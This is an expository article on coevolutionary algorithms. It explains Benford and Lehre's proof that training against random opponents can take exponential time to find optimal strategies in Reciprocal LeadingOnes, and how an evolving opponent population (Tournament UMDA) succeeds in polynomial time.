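# Can training against random opponents miss the counterstrategies a game requires?

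## Games, strategies and the three kinds of training opponent

A computer program can learn a game by playing it many times and keeping whatever leads to wins. Researchers have trained very strong chess, Go and poker programs this way, without using records of human games. But a program that learns only from results gets no feedback that would correct a mistake its opponents never punish. So it matters whether training against random or unchanging opponents can leave a program without the moves it needs, and how long the program would take to find them.

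Training against random opponents can miss the counterstrategies a game requires, as Benford and Lehre (2025) proved for at least one game in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*. They studied Reciprocal LeadingOnes, a simple game of n successive challenges and responses, and showed that evolution against random opponents almost certainly needs a number of games that grows exponentially with n. This happens because some of the moves the learner has to get right have almost no effect on whether it wins or loses against a random opponent. Too little variety can't be the cause, since the opponents are drawn at random from all possible strategies, and Benford and Lehre describe them as "maximally diverse, but representative of a fixed environment".

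### Games and strategies

The games here have two players, who take turns and can see the whole board. There are no dice rolls, and every game ends with one winner and one loser.

A strategy is a complete rule saying which move to make in every position of the game, including positions that may never come up. For a small game it is just a table with one entry per position. A counterstrategy is narrower: it is the set of moves that defeats a particular opposing strategy, or punishes a particular mistake. An optimal strategy guarantees the best achievable result whatever the opponent does. In a win-or-lose game of this sort one of the two sides can always force a win, so the interesting optimal strategies are the ones that win every game from that side. (On the other side every strategy is trivially optimal, since the best result that player can guarantee is a loss.)

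A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategies may be randomised, as in rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose each throw a third of the time at equilibrium. If one player can force a win, that player's optimal strategy and any strategy for the loser form an equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching.

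### A small example: Subtraction Nim from 6

Benford and Lehre (2024), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, illustrate these ideas with Subtraction Nim. The game starts with a heap of 6 objects. Players take turns removing 1 or 2, and a player who cannot move loses.

A strategy can be written as six digits, where the nth digit is the number to take from a heap of n. Suppose the first player uses 122111 and the second uses 122122. From a heap of 6, the first player takes 1 and leaves 5. The second player takes 2 and leaves 3. The first player takes 2 and leaves 1. The second player takes the last one, so the first player has no move and loses.

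A player who leaves a multiple of 3 can always win, because whether the opponent then takes 1 or 2, the player can take the other amount and leave the next multiple of 3 down, until the heap is empty. The heap starts at 6, so the second player can do this from the start. Written as a string, this rule is 12\*12\*, where a star means that either digit will do.

One in eight strategies for this game is optimal. At position 1 the only legal move is to take 1, and the other five positions offer two choices each, which gives 32 strategies. The winning rule fixes the choices at positions 2, 4 and 5 and leaves the other two free, so 4 of the 32 are optimal. Someone who picked strategies by tossing a coin for each choice would find an optimal one after eight tries on average, so almost any training method looks good on this game, whatever opponents it uses.

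Optimal strategies are rarer for larger heaps. From a heap of 30, the second player must get 19 free choices right, and only 1 strategy in 524,288 is optimal. From a heap of 99, it is 1 in 2^65, or about 1 in 37 billion billion. Rarity alone does not make a game hard to learn, because a learner that can tell which of its choices are wrong can fix them one at a time, and 65 corrections are not many. The difficulty depends on whether the learner can find its mistakes from the results of its games.

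In the 6 game, a second player might make only one mistake, taking 1 instead of 2 at position 5. If it takes 1 at position 3, the counterstrategy is to take 1 at position 6, 1 at position 4 and 2 at position 2. An opponent who plays those moves wins every time, but one who chooses each move by coin toss must get all three right and so wins only one game in eight. In a game with a heap of 99, the second player could make the same mistake at position 98, play perfectly otherwise and take 1 at every multiple of 3. A random opponent would then have to make 34 right moves in a row to win, which happens about once in 17 billion games. The learner would win billions of games without any sign of the mistake.

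This arithmetic covers one particular player and does not rule out a cleverer way of learning from random opponents. The 2025 theorem rules this out on Reciprocal LeadingOnes for a very broad class of evolutionary algorithms.

Working backwards from the end of the game gives the optimal strategy for Subtraction Nim without machine learning, in a number of steps proportional to the number of positions. This method fails when there are too many positions to list, as in chess or Go. The small games serve as test cases because their optimal strategies are known, so one can measure exactly how long a learner takes to find them.

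### Evolution, coevolution and runtime

An evolutionary algorithm searches by keeping a population of candidate solutions, scoring them, and building new candidates from the better ones. It usually copies a good candidate with a few random changes (mutation) or mixes parts of two good candidates. Here the candidates are strategies, and their scores come from playing games.

In coevolution, candidates earn their scores by playing other evolving candidates. The hope is that this starts what *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (Lehre, 2022) calls an "arms race", in which each improvement on one side pushes the other to improve. Self-play is the broader practice of training a program against itself, its copies or its earlier versions, and it includes coevolution within a single population.

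Lehre also describes when such methods make sense. A strategy made of n yes-or-no decisions is one of 2^n possibilities, far too many to try in turn. The players do not understand the rule that turns a pair of strategies into a result, but they can play as often as they like and see who won. Because they learn only by playing, an algorithm's runtime is the number of games it plays before it first holds an optimal strategy, even if it cannot tell that the strategy is optimal. Keeping the strategy is a separate problem, and Benford and Lehre (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* that an algorithm with strong enough mutation will always lose it again.

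These algorithms make random choices, so a runtime result holds only with some probability. "With high probability" means that the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as the game grows. In the 2025 paper on Reciprocal LeadingOnes, that chance is at most 1 in n^K, where K is a constant chosen beforehand. With K = 2 and n = 100, the bound is 1 in 10,000. "Overwhelming probability" is stronger and means that the chance of failure is exponentially small. In the result about random opponents, it is at most 1 in 2^(n/8).

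In that paper, the evolving population needs a number of games at most proportional to n² log³ n, which is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Evolution against random opponents needs at least 2^(n/8), which is exponential.

| n | n² | 2^(n/8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2,500 | 76 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 5,800 |
| 200 | 40,000 | about 34 million |
| 400 | 160,000 | about 1.1 million billion |
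| 800 | 640,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The exponential is smaller until n is a little over 100, then becomes far larger. At a billion games a second, the last entry in the middle column would take less than a thousandth of a second, and the last entry in the right column would take about 40 trillion years. The logarithms multiply n² by roughly 300 at n = 800, and the constants in such proofs can be large, but both only change where the curves cross.

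### Random, fixed and learned opponents

A random opponent plays a strategy drawn uniformly at random from all possible strategies, with a new one drawn for each game. In Subtraction Nim this is equivalent to tossing a coin at every move, because no position occurs twice in one game. In bigger games the meaning of "random" depends on how the experimenters represent strategies. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) describes each player of the board game Othello by 64 weights, one for each square of the board, and creates random opponents by drawing all 64 at random. Those opponents follow a consistent but usually mediocre plan.

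A fixed opponent, or set of opponents, does not change while the learner trains. It might be a program written by hand or an old version of the learner. It can be much stronger than a random opponent, and scores from different days are comparable. But the learner may find out how to beat this opponent and little else. In *Evolution of Neural Networks to Play the Game of Dots-and-Boxes*, an early experiment on the pencil-and-paper game, networks that evolved against one easy opponent soon won nearly nine in ten games against it, while networks that evolved against a different opponent did poorly against the easy one. Better learners can still have this problem. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a game-playing strategy. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, won 78 per cent of its games against the five opponents it had trained on and 34 per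 cent against five it had not.

Random opponents change from game to game, but the mixture they are drawn from, like a fixed opponent, stays the same however good or bad the learner gets.

A learned opponent is trained or selected to beat the learner, so it can adapt to how the learner plays. For example, a player in the 99 game might make its only mistake at position 98. Opponents that have learned to play correctly at every position below 97, but still choose by coin toss at 99 and 97, punish that mistake in one game out of four, compared with one in 17 billion for random opponents. These opponents also win more often, so selection makes them more common. Training against learned opponents has its own problems, including cycling through the same strategies and forgetting earlier lessons, and is not guaranteed to succeed in general.

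### Average and worst-case performance

Jaśkowski and colleagues point out that the "best strategy" for a learner to find could be the one with the highest expected result or the one with the smallest worst-case loss, and that one has to choose between these definitions before comparing methods.

The average performance of a strategy s is the mean of G(s, t), the result s gets against opponent t, over opponents drawn from a given distribution. Researchers usually draw opponents uniformly at random. Chong, Tiňo and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, call the resulting score generalisation performance and estimate it by playing a large sample of random test strategies. Sampling is the only practical method because, even for tic-tac-toe, the exact figure would require games against about 3.47 × 10^162 different opponents, according to Jaśkowski,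 Liskowski and colleagues (2016) in *The Performance Profile*.

A strategy's worst-case performance is its result against the most damaging opponent, the minimum of G(s, t) over all t. Maximin optimisation, the goal in Lehre's paper, is the search for the strategy whose minimum is highest. In a win-or-lose game, a strategy scores a win on this measure only if it beats every opponent, so a strategy that loses to one opponent scores the same as one that loses to all of them.

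In subtraction Nim from 6, the second player with the mistake at position 5 wins 87.5 per cent of games against random opponents, but its worst case is a certain loss. The worst case is the same in the 99 game, where the average against random opponents is so close to 100 per cent that no realistic number of test games would distinguish it from a perfect record.

Much of the disagreement about random opponents comes from judging by different goals. In the 2013 Othello experiments, evolution against random opponents had an average result of about 86 per cent against random opponents, level with the best method tested, while pure coevolution scored only about 80. When players from all five methods then played each other, those trained against random opponents finished fourth. This tournament also measured an average rather than the worst case, but its stronger field was enough to put pure coevolution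 within a single population ahead of evolution against random opponents. Pure coevolution with two separate populations still came last.

So an experiment in which training against random opponents works well does not contradict the theorem about Reciprocal LeadingOnes. The theorem is about finding an optimal strategy, one that no opponent can beat, and a learner can have a nearly perfect average result without finding one. The right standard depends on which opponents the learner will meet. Jaśkowski and colleagues say that the choice cannot be settled without assuming how often different strategies turn up in the real world, which is usually hard to know. The average seems a sensible target for a program that will play casual opponents, but it is a poor one when opponents look for mistakes, as people who attack language models do.

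## The proof that evolution against random opponents can need exponential time

In Reciprocal LeadingOnes with 100 levels, a strategy can have 160 wrong answers out of 200 and still win all but about one in a million games against random opponents. Benford and Lehre's theorem about random opponents depends on this.

### The rules of Reciprocal LeadingOnes

The game has n levels, played in order from n down to 1. At each level one player is the challenger and the other is the responder. The challenger picks one of two challenges, a or b, and the responder picks one of two answers. The players swap roles if the answer is wrong and keep them if it is right. The first player starts as challenger, and whoever is challenger after level 1 has been played loses.

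The players do all this by taking turns to move one marker between positions. Level 3 works like this:

| Marker at | Player to move | Legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c3 | challenger | a3 or b3 |
| a3 or b3 | responder | c2 (right answer) or d3 (wrong answer) |
| d3 | challenger | c2 only |

After a right answer, the marker is at c2 and it is the challenger's turn, so the challenger has to challenge again. After a wrong answer, the marker is at d3 and the challenger is forced to move it to c2. The responder then has to move from c2 and becomes the new challenger. The last position is c0, where the player to move has no legal move and loses. Each level has four positions, so the game has 4n + 1 positions, counting c0.

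In one complete game with three levels, the learner moves second and answers every challenge correctly except b2. The opponent answers everything correctly and challenges with a3 and b2.

1. The opponent moves from c3 to a3.
2. The learner answers correctly by moving to c2.
3. The opponent, still challenger, moves to b2.
4. The learner answers wrongly by moving to d2.
5. The opponent makes the forced move to c1.
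6. The learner, now challenger, moves to a1.
7. The opponent answers correctly by moving to c0.
8. The learner has no move and loses.

If the opponent had chosen a2 at step 3, the learner would have made no mistake and won. The learner would also have won if the opponent had answered a1 wrongly at step 7, because a second wrong answer would have swapped the roles back. In general, the second player wins exactly when the two players together give an even number of wrong answers.

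At each level, a strategy chooses which challenge to set, how to answer a, and how to answer b. With three levels, that gives 2^9 = 512 strategies. A strategy for the second player is optimal only if it answers both a and b correctly on every level. If it does, the second player stays responder to the end and wins. If it gets one answer wrong, say at b2, an opponent who always answers correctly and challenges with b2 will beat it. If the second player also makes a mistake before level 2, this opponent becomes responder sooner and still wins. The second player's choice of challenges doesn't affect whether its strategy is optimal, because an optimal second player never has to set one.

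So 2n of the 3n choices have to be right, and 1 strategy in 4^n is optimal, which is 1 in 64 for three levels and about 1 in 10^60 for 100. Each game also passes through only one of a and b at each level, so a learner can win without a mistake in a game that uses only half of its answers.

### How the penalty for a mistake disappears

Suppose the learner answers every challenge correctly except one, with r more challenges to follow. After its mistake, the learner becomes challenger and stays challenger until the opponent answers wrongly. A wrong answer swaps the roles back, and the learner then wins because it makes no more mistakes. To win, the opponent therefore has to get all r remaining answers right, which a random opponent does in only 1 game out of 2^r, by the same arithmetic as in Subtraction Nim. For r = 20, that is one game in 1,048,576. If the learner answers wrongly only at b,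 the opponent also has to pick b, which halves the chance again.

One might suspect that this only happens to learners that are already nearly perfect, but it holds for every strategy. Let W be the learner's chance of winning if it enters some level as responder, and L its chance if it enters as challenger. The gap W − L measures how much the role matters. When the levels have run out, the responder has won and the challenger has lost, so the gap is 1. Now go back up one level. If the learner is challenger there, the opponent answers by coin toss, and the learner's chance is (W + L)/2. If the learner is responder, its chance depends on its own two answers:

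- With both answers right, it stays responder and its chance is W. The new gap is half the old one.
- With one right and one wrong, the opponent's random choice between a and b decides. The chance is (W + L)/2, and the new gap is 0.
- With both wrong, it always becomes challenger and its chance is L. The new gap is half the old one with the sign reversed.

The gap therefore at least halves at every level, and with r challenges left it is at most 1 in 2^r. An answer affects the result only by deciding who has which role at the next level. So changing any one answer that has r challenges after it shifts the learner's win rate against random opponents by at most 1 in 2^r, whatever the rest of its strategy.

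If a learner has one right and one wrong answer at level 1, it wins exactly half of its games against random opponents, whatever it does at the other levels. Learning therefore has to start from the end of the game and work back.

The table shows how the win rate grows for a learner that answers the last k challenges correctly and all earlier ones by coin toss.

| Last challenges answered correctly (k) | Win rate against random opponents | Losses |
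| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,048 |
| 20 | 99.99995% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 40 | | 1 in 2.2 trillion |

Once the learner has about 30 levels right, it will probably play a billion games without losing, and each further level doubles the number of games needed to see a loss.

Reciprocal LeadingOnes takes its name from LeadingOnes, a standard test problem in which the score of a string of 0s and 1s is the number of 1s before the first 0. A learner has to get the digits of LeadingOnes right in order too, but a simple evolutionary algorithm can do this efficiently. Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, note that an algorithm that keeps one string and mutates it needs a number of tries proportional to n² on average, where n is the length of the string. Reciprocal LeadingOnes is harder against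 random opponents because each further level is worth half as much as the one before, whereas each further correct digit in LeadingOnes adds at least a full point.

Watching the moves would not make the penalty any larger. Suppose a learner keeps a tally for each answer of how many games it went on to win. If its other answers are right, it still has to give the wrong answer about 2^r times before it sees that answer lose once. (There are better uses for a record of the moves, and the theorem does not cover them.)

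Better fixed opponents help only when few challenges remain. If the opponents get each answer right nine times in ten, they punish a mistake with 20 challenges to come in 12 per cent of games. With 100 challenges to come, they punish it in about 1 game in 38,000, and with 200, in 1 in 1.4 billion, so the chance falls more slowly but still exponentially. A fixed opponent that never makes a mistake fails too. Against it, a learner that starts with coin-toss answers wins only if it answers all n challenges correctly, which happens about once in 10^30 games when n is 100. The learner loses practically every game, and its losses don't show which of its answers were right. Benford and Lehre identify both cases, opponents much weaker and opponents much stronger than the learner, as causes of what they call "loss of fitness signal".

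### What the theorem states

The calculation so far shows that a particular kind of learner would have trouble. A proof that every evolutionary algorithm does must rule out an algorithm that starts with the strategy "answer everything correctly" and succeeds in its first game. This problem affects all results of this type. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, observes that if there is only one possible problem, an algorithm with the solution written into it solves it in a single try. A meaningful lower bound therefore needs a class of problems with different solutions.

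Benford and Lehre get such a class by relabelling the answers. Let z be a string of n digits, each 0 or 1. In the game RLO(z), the two possible answers at each level are labelled 0 and 1, and the right one is the digit of z for that level. The wrong answer leads to a position with one forced move, as d did before. For example, if z = 101, the right answers at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 1. These games differ only in their labels, and the original is the one where z is all 1s.

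A strategy is now a string of 3n digits that is valid in every RLO(z): n digits for the challenges, n for the answers to a, and n for the answers to b. It is optimal for RLO(z) exactly when both sets of answers equal z. So no strategy is optimal for two different values of z, and finding an optimal strategy means finding z.

The theorem applies to any algorithm that repeatedly picks a strategy, plays one game with it against a random opponent, and receives the result, a win or a loss. The algorithm can pick its first strategy at random, and it can pick each later one by any rule that uses the strategies it has tried and their results.

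This description goes back to Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*. They call it black-box optimisation because the algorithm can learn about the problem only by submitting candidates and receiving their values. The description covers algorithms that use populations of any size, mutate strategies, mix parents, keep archives of old strategies, or play the same strategy many times to get a more reliable estimate.

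Theorem 6.1 applies to any algorithm of this kind when each result comes from one game of RLO(z), in which the algorithm's strategy moves second against an opponent drawn uniformly at random from all 2^(3n) strategies. For every such algorithm, there is some z for which the probability of trying an optimal strategy in fewer than 2^(n/8) games is at most 1 in 2^(n/8).

Every algorithm does badly on some z, but which z depends on the algorithm. For example, an algorithm that always starts by answering 1 everywhere is perfect for one z and fails on others.

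The model puts no limit on how much the algorithm may compute between games, which makes a lower bound in it strong. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. In the black-box model, however, a network with n points takes at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 tries, because the algorithm can ask about every pair of points, which reveals the whole network, and then compute for as long as it needs to find the answer. If a lower bound in this model is exponential, more computation cannot help, because the results don't contain the information needed.

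Earlier results of this type were narrower. For example, *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) proves that one traditional evolutionary algorithm cannot efficiently solve a problem called Diagonal. That algorithm keeps a single candidate, makes mutated copies of it, and continues with the best copy.

### The proof

Benford and Lehre first show that games with the same right answers on their last levels are almost impossible to tell apart by playing random opponents. They then show that an algorithm that cannot tell many games apart cannot find the solution to most of them.

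The first part (Lemma E.1) compares the games RLO(z) and RLO(z′), played by the same learner against the same random opponent. The strings z and z′ have the same digits on the last m levels and may differ elsewhere. An answer that is right in one game may be wrong in the other, so when m levels remain, the learner may be challenger in one game and responder in the other.

If the learner has the same role in both games at this point, the two games are identical from then on, because the strategies and the remaining rules are the same. If the roles differ, then at the next level the learner challenges and the opponent answers in one game, while the opponent challenges and the learner answers in the other. If both answers are right, or both are wrong, the roles still differ afterwards. If only one answer is right, only one of the games swaps roles, and the two games are identical from then on.

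The opponent's answer is a coin toss, independent of everything before it. So whatever the learner does, the two games merge at this level with probability 1/2. They can end with different results only if they fail to merge at every one of the m levels, which happens with probability at most 1/2^m. With 20 levels in common, the results differ in at most about one pair of games in a million, even if every earlier level has opposite right answers.

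This step depends on the opponents answering at random. If learner and opponent both answered the last m challenges correctly, the games would never merge and the results would always differ. An evolving population of opponents can reach this state, which is how it finds an optimal strategy in polynomial time.

The second part of the proof (Lemma E.5) fixes the digits of z on the last n/3 levels to be 1 and lets the other 2n/3 digits vary, which gives a family of 2^(2n/3) games. It considers one copy of the algorithm running on each game, with all copies using the same random numbers for their own choices. The copies all begin with the same strategy.

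By the first part, the chance that this strategy wins is almost the same in every game of the family. The highest and the lowest chance differ by at most 1 in 2^(n/3). So one can decide the results of all the games with a single random number between 0 and 1, by recording a win in each game whose winning chance is above that number. Every copy on its own still gets wins and losses with the correct probabilities. All the copies get the same result unless the number falls into the narrow band between the lowest and the highest chance. (Mathematicians call this kind of construction a coupling.)

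As long as all the copies have received the same results, they have also tried the same strategies. Each strategy is optimal in at most one game of the family. So after t games at most t copies can have found an optimal strategy, out of 2^(2n/3). The probability that the copies received different results at any point in those t games is at most t in 2^(n/3). Averaged over the family, the probability of success within t games is therefore at most

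t / 2^(2n/3) + t / 2^(n/3).

The first term is the chance of guessing the solution. The second is the chance that at least one result gave information that distinguishes the games. With t = 2^(n/8), the sum is below 2^(-n/8) for all but very small n. Since this is an average over the family, at least one game in the family has a success probability no higher than that, which proves the theorem.

For n = 240, the last 80 levels are fixed and the family contains 2^160 games. The algorithm plays about a billion (2^30) matches. Its chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 2^130, and the chance that any result distinguished between games in the family is at most 1 in 2^50, or about one in a million billion. The theorem only requires the sum of these two chances to be below 1 in 2^30.

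The argument leaves a lot of room to strengthen the result. Fixing half of the levels instead of a third gives the same conclusion for up to 2^(n/4) games, with a failure probability of at most 2 in 2^(n/4). The average success probability is also so small that, for nearly every game in the family, the algorithm is very unlikely to succeed, so the bad z in the theorem is not a rare exception. Any other pattern of fixed digits would work as well as all 1s, so the algorithm will almost certainly fail on a z picked at random from all 2^n strings.

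The upper levels of the game come close to the problem Droste and colleagues call the needle in the haystack, where one secret candidate has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. No method for that problem does better on average than trying the candidates in random order, which means trying about half of them. In Reciprocal LeadingOnes, the learner does get information about the last levels, so its win rate climbs quickly at first, but it can't use that information to learn anything about the earlier levels.

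### From some labelling to every labelling

Theorem 6.1 leaves open whether a given algorithm is slow on the original game, where all the right answers have the label 1. An algorithm that starts with a string of 1s solves that game immediately. This would be cheating, but ruling it out requires a definition.

In their 2010 paper, Lehre and Witt call a way of producing new candidates unbiased if it meets two conditions. First, it treats the values 0 and 1 alike, so that exchanging 0 and 1 in some places in all the earlier candidates has the same effect on the new one. Second, it treats all places in the string alike, so that reordering the digits of the earlier candidates reorders those of the new one in the same way. They argue that if a digit represents a setting such as "high temperature", the search should work equally well whether the user writes that setting as 0 or 1, or puts it first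 or last in the string. Flipping a random digit is unbiased, and so is the usual mutation, which flips each digit with some fixed probability.

In Corollary 6.2, Benford and Lehre prove the bound for every z, including the original game, for algorithms that choose their first strategy uniformly at random and produce all later ones in an unbiased way. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the answers at the levels where two strings z differ turns one RLO(z) into the other. An unbiased algorithm behaves the same way before and after the exchange, so its runtime has the same distribution on all 2^n games. By the theorem, it is slow on at least one of these games, so it is slow on all of them.

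Lehre and Witt's own proofs covered only algorithms that produce each new candidate from a single parent. The definition behind Corollary 6.2 also includes algorithms that mix parents, because it allows a new strategy to depend on any number of earlier ones. The proof uses only the condition about 0 and 1, so it still works for algorithms that don't treat all places alike. One example is an algorithm that mixes parents by cutting both strings at one point and joining the pieces, which tends to keep neighbouring digits together.

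### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the algorithm receives only the result of each game. If it also received a record of the moves and knew the general form of the game, it could read all n right answers from one game, won or lost. At every level of RLO(z), the marker passes through the position that the right answer leads to, either directly or after passing through the position that the wrong answer leads to. The right answer's position is easy to recognise because it is the one where the next player can choose between a and b.

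A learner that doesn't know the form of the game needs only a little more. When two players move at random, each answer at each level comes up in about a quarter of the games. For a game with 100 levels, 40 such games have a more than 99 per cent chance of showing every legal move at least once. The learner can then map the game and work backwards from the end. Random opponents are very good for this purpose because they try every move. The exponential time comes from combining random opponents with a learner that only counts wins and losses.

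Many learning programs fall in between. Some estimate the value of each position from the values of the positions that follow it, without waiting for the end of the game. The theorem does not cover these programs, and in principle they can detect differences that would otherwise take 2^r game results to notice. In practice, numerical precision may limit them. With 60 challenges to come, such a program would have to distinguish a certain win from a winning chance of 1 − 1/2^60, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. It would have to store the chance of losing instead.

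The algorithm also can't use the answers at one level to guess those at another. In the original game, the right answer is "move to c, not to d" at every level. A person who had worked this out for the last ten levels would try it on the others, and would have an optimal strategy after a few thousand games at most. An unbiased algorithm can't do this, because it doesn't use the fact that the answers share a label. When z is random, the answers follow no pattern, so a person couldn't do this either.

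How much this matters for other games depends on whether the right moves in hard positions resemble the right moves in easy ones. Benford and Lehre point out in their earlier paper that games too large for a table with one entry per position would need a model that chooses moves from features of the position. Such a model applies what it learns in one position to others that look similar. This could lead it to the right moves in the upper levels without its ever having been punished there, or to the wrong ones. Language models are the extreme case, because they start adversarial training with a great deal of general knowledge.

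The game is artificial and very easy to solve by working backwards from c0, the method that also solves Subtraction Nim. With 800 levels, this takes one pass over 3,201 positions, whereas learning from results against random opponents almost certainly takes at least 1.3 × 10^30 games. The difficulty therefore comes from the way of learning, not from the complexity of the game. Benford and Lehre chose such a simple game because a proof about a full-scale real game is generally not feasible.

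In Reciprocal LeadingOnes, as in some real games, some mistakes lose the game only if the opponent follows up with a long series of precise moves. Subtraction Nim has this property, as the player with its one mistake at position 98 showed, although Benford and Lehre do not prove a lower bound for that game. Chess probably has it too, since an opponent who moves at random will hardly ever turn an extra queen into a checkmate. Games in which a mistake loses at once, or loses points that the learner can see, don't have it, and training against random opponents can work well there. The difficulty depends on how many exact moves in a row it takes to punish the mistake. A random opponent will find three or four often enough, but finding 40 would take about a trillion games.

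## How an evolving population of opponents finds the same strategy in polynomial time

An opponent that answers the last 40 levels correctly will almost always punish a mistake just before them, whereas a random opponent almost never will. The difficulty is getting such opponents without knowing the right answers in advance. Benford and Lehre prove that Tournament UMDA, a simple coevolutionary algorithm, produces them as it runs and finds an optimal strategy for Reciprocal LeadingOnes in a number of games that grows roughly as n².

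### One generation of Tournament UMDA

*Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018) places the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm (UMDA) in a family of methods that evolve the procedure for generating solutions instead of the solutions themselves. In Tournament UMDA, the procedure is a table with one row for every position where a player has a choice, and each row gives the probability of each legal move. Reciprocal LeadingOnes with 100 levels has 300 rows, three for each level. Every probability starts at 1/2.

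The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Draw two strategies from the table, choosing each move independently with the probabilities in its row.
2. Play one game between them, with the first one drawn moving first.
3. Keep the winner and discard the loser.
4. At positions where the table is still undecided, occasionally replace the winner's move with a random one.
5. After μ games, set each probability in the table to the share of the μ kept strategies that choose that move.
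6. Raise any probability below a floor γ to γ, and lower any above 1 − γ to 1 − γ.

The population size is μ, and each generation takes μ games. Only the table carries over to the next generation. It doesn't record which moves occurred together, so a new strategy can combine one winner's answer at level 5 with another winner's answer at level 6.

Both players come from the same table, so in the first generation every strategy meets the kind of random opponent that makes the game exponentially hard. The table then changes, and the opponents change with it.

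The floor in step 6 keeps every move available, because a move whose probability reached 0 would never appear in a later strategy. Krejca and Witt give 1/n as the usual floor, while Benford and Lehre use 1/(100n) in their theorem. A lower floor lets the algorithm play more accurately once it has learned the game. With 100 levels and every right answer at its highest allowed probability, 98 per cent of the strategies drawn from the table are optimal with a floor of 1/(100n), compared with about 13 per cent with a floor of 1/n.

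### Why the algorithm learns the last level first

In the first generation, half of the games reach challenge a at level 1 (a1), where the responder wins with the right answer and loses with the wrong one. If the responder wins, the kept strategy has the right answer, and if the responder loses, the kept strategy is the challenger's, whose own answer to a1 is right half the time. The kept strategy therefore has the right answer in 75 per cent of the games that reach a1 and 50 per cent of those that don't, or 62.5 per cent overall. With a population of 300, about 188 of the kept strategies have the right answer, and the table entry rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

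The same calculation gives no change at level 2. A right answer there only decides who is responder at level 1, where everybody answers by coin toss, so neither role is worth more than the other. Once the answers at level 1 improve, the responder's role becomes valuable, and so do right answers at level 2.

Let W again be a learner's chance of winning if it enters a level as responder, and L its chance if it enters as challenger. Suppose that at the level before, the learner answers correctly with probability A and the opponent with probability B. If the learner enters that earlier level as responder, its chance of winning is AW + (1 − A)L. If it enters as challenger, its chance is (1 − B)W + BL. The difference between them is

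(A + B − 1)(W − L).

So each level multiplies the value of being responder by A + B − 1. Against random opponents, B stays at 1/2, so the value at least halves at every level however good the learner becomes. Tournament UMDA draws the learner and opponent from the same table, so A and B are equal and the factor is 2A − 1. This starts at 0, no better than with random opponents, but approaches 1 as the population learns. If everyone answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.998, and a role keeps 82 per cent of its value after 99 levels.

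The next table shows the probability of a right answer at the last three levels, leaving out steps 4 and 6. The values come from Benford and Lehre's formula for the probability that a winner contains a given move, applied to a population so large that chance has no effect.

| Generation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| 4 | 91% | 67% | 52% |
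| 6 | 97% | 84% | 61% |
| 8 | 99% | 95% | 77% |

Level 3 gets almost no help in the first four generations and then improves quickly. Learning at each level trails learning at the next level of the game by about three generations, so the time to learn all the levels should be roughly proportional to their number.

In the proof, a level counts as learned when both right answers have a probability of at least 1 − 1/(50n) and neither challenge has a probability below 1/8. If a player makes a mistake and every later level is learned, that player becomes the challenger and loses unless someone makes a mistake at one of the remaining levels. Its chance of avoiding a loss is therefore at most 2 per cent for any n.

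### How challengers and responders correct each other

A level also has to be tested on both its challenges. If nearly all strategies challenge with b, a wrong answer to a does little harm, and strategies that contain it keep winning. Benford and Lehre therefore track, for each level, the probability q that a strategy challenges with a, the probability x that it answers a correctly, and the probability y that it answers b correctly.

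When the later levels are learned, a right answer wins the game and a wrong one loses it, almost without exception. The average change in one generation is then very nearly

- new q = q × [1 + (y − x)(1 − q)]
- new x = x × [1 + q(1 − x)]
- new y = y × [1 + (1 − q)(1 − y)]

The first formula describes the challengers. If the population answers b better than a (y > x), strategies that challenge with a win more often, and q rises. The other two formulas describe the responders. The right answer to a spreads at a rate proportional to q, because it helps only against opponents who challenge with a.

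Suppose that at the start only 20 per cent of the population's strategies answer *a* correctly, while 95 per cent answer *b* correctly, and only 10 per cent challenge with *a*.

| Generation | Challenge with a (q) | Right answer to a (x) | Right answer to b (y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 28% | 24% | over 99% |
| 4 | 60% | 38% | over 99% |
| 6 | 84% | 71% | over 99% |
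| 8 | 89% | 97% | over 99% |

In the first four generations, answers to the challenge *a* hardly improve, but *a*, which exposes the weak answers, becomes six times as common. Responders that answer *a* incorrectly then lose most of their games, so the answers improve. By generation 8 the weakness is gone, and challenging with *a* no longer gives an advantage.

Random opponents would vary the challenges well, since half of their challenges would be a without any learning. But they lack the skill to keep the advantage after the mistake. An evolving population has that skill, but its challenges are not guaranteed to stay varied. In the example, q ends up at 89 per cent, which leaves b below the 1/8 that the proof requires. The three formulas don't bring b back up, because the first one leaves q unchanged once x and y are equal.

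### Keeping undecided entries near one half

A table entry that doesn't affect who wins still changes between generations, because the algorithm estimates it from a finite sample. With a population of 300, an entry at 0.5 typically moves by about 0.03 per generation, and these random steps add up to about 0.2 over 50 generations. Researchers call this genetic drift. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2019) relates it to the general fact that a random process with no average tendency in either direction still ends up at the edge of its range.

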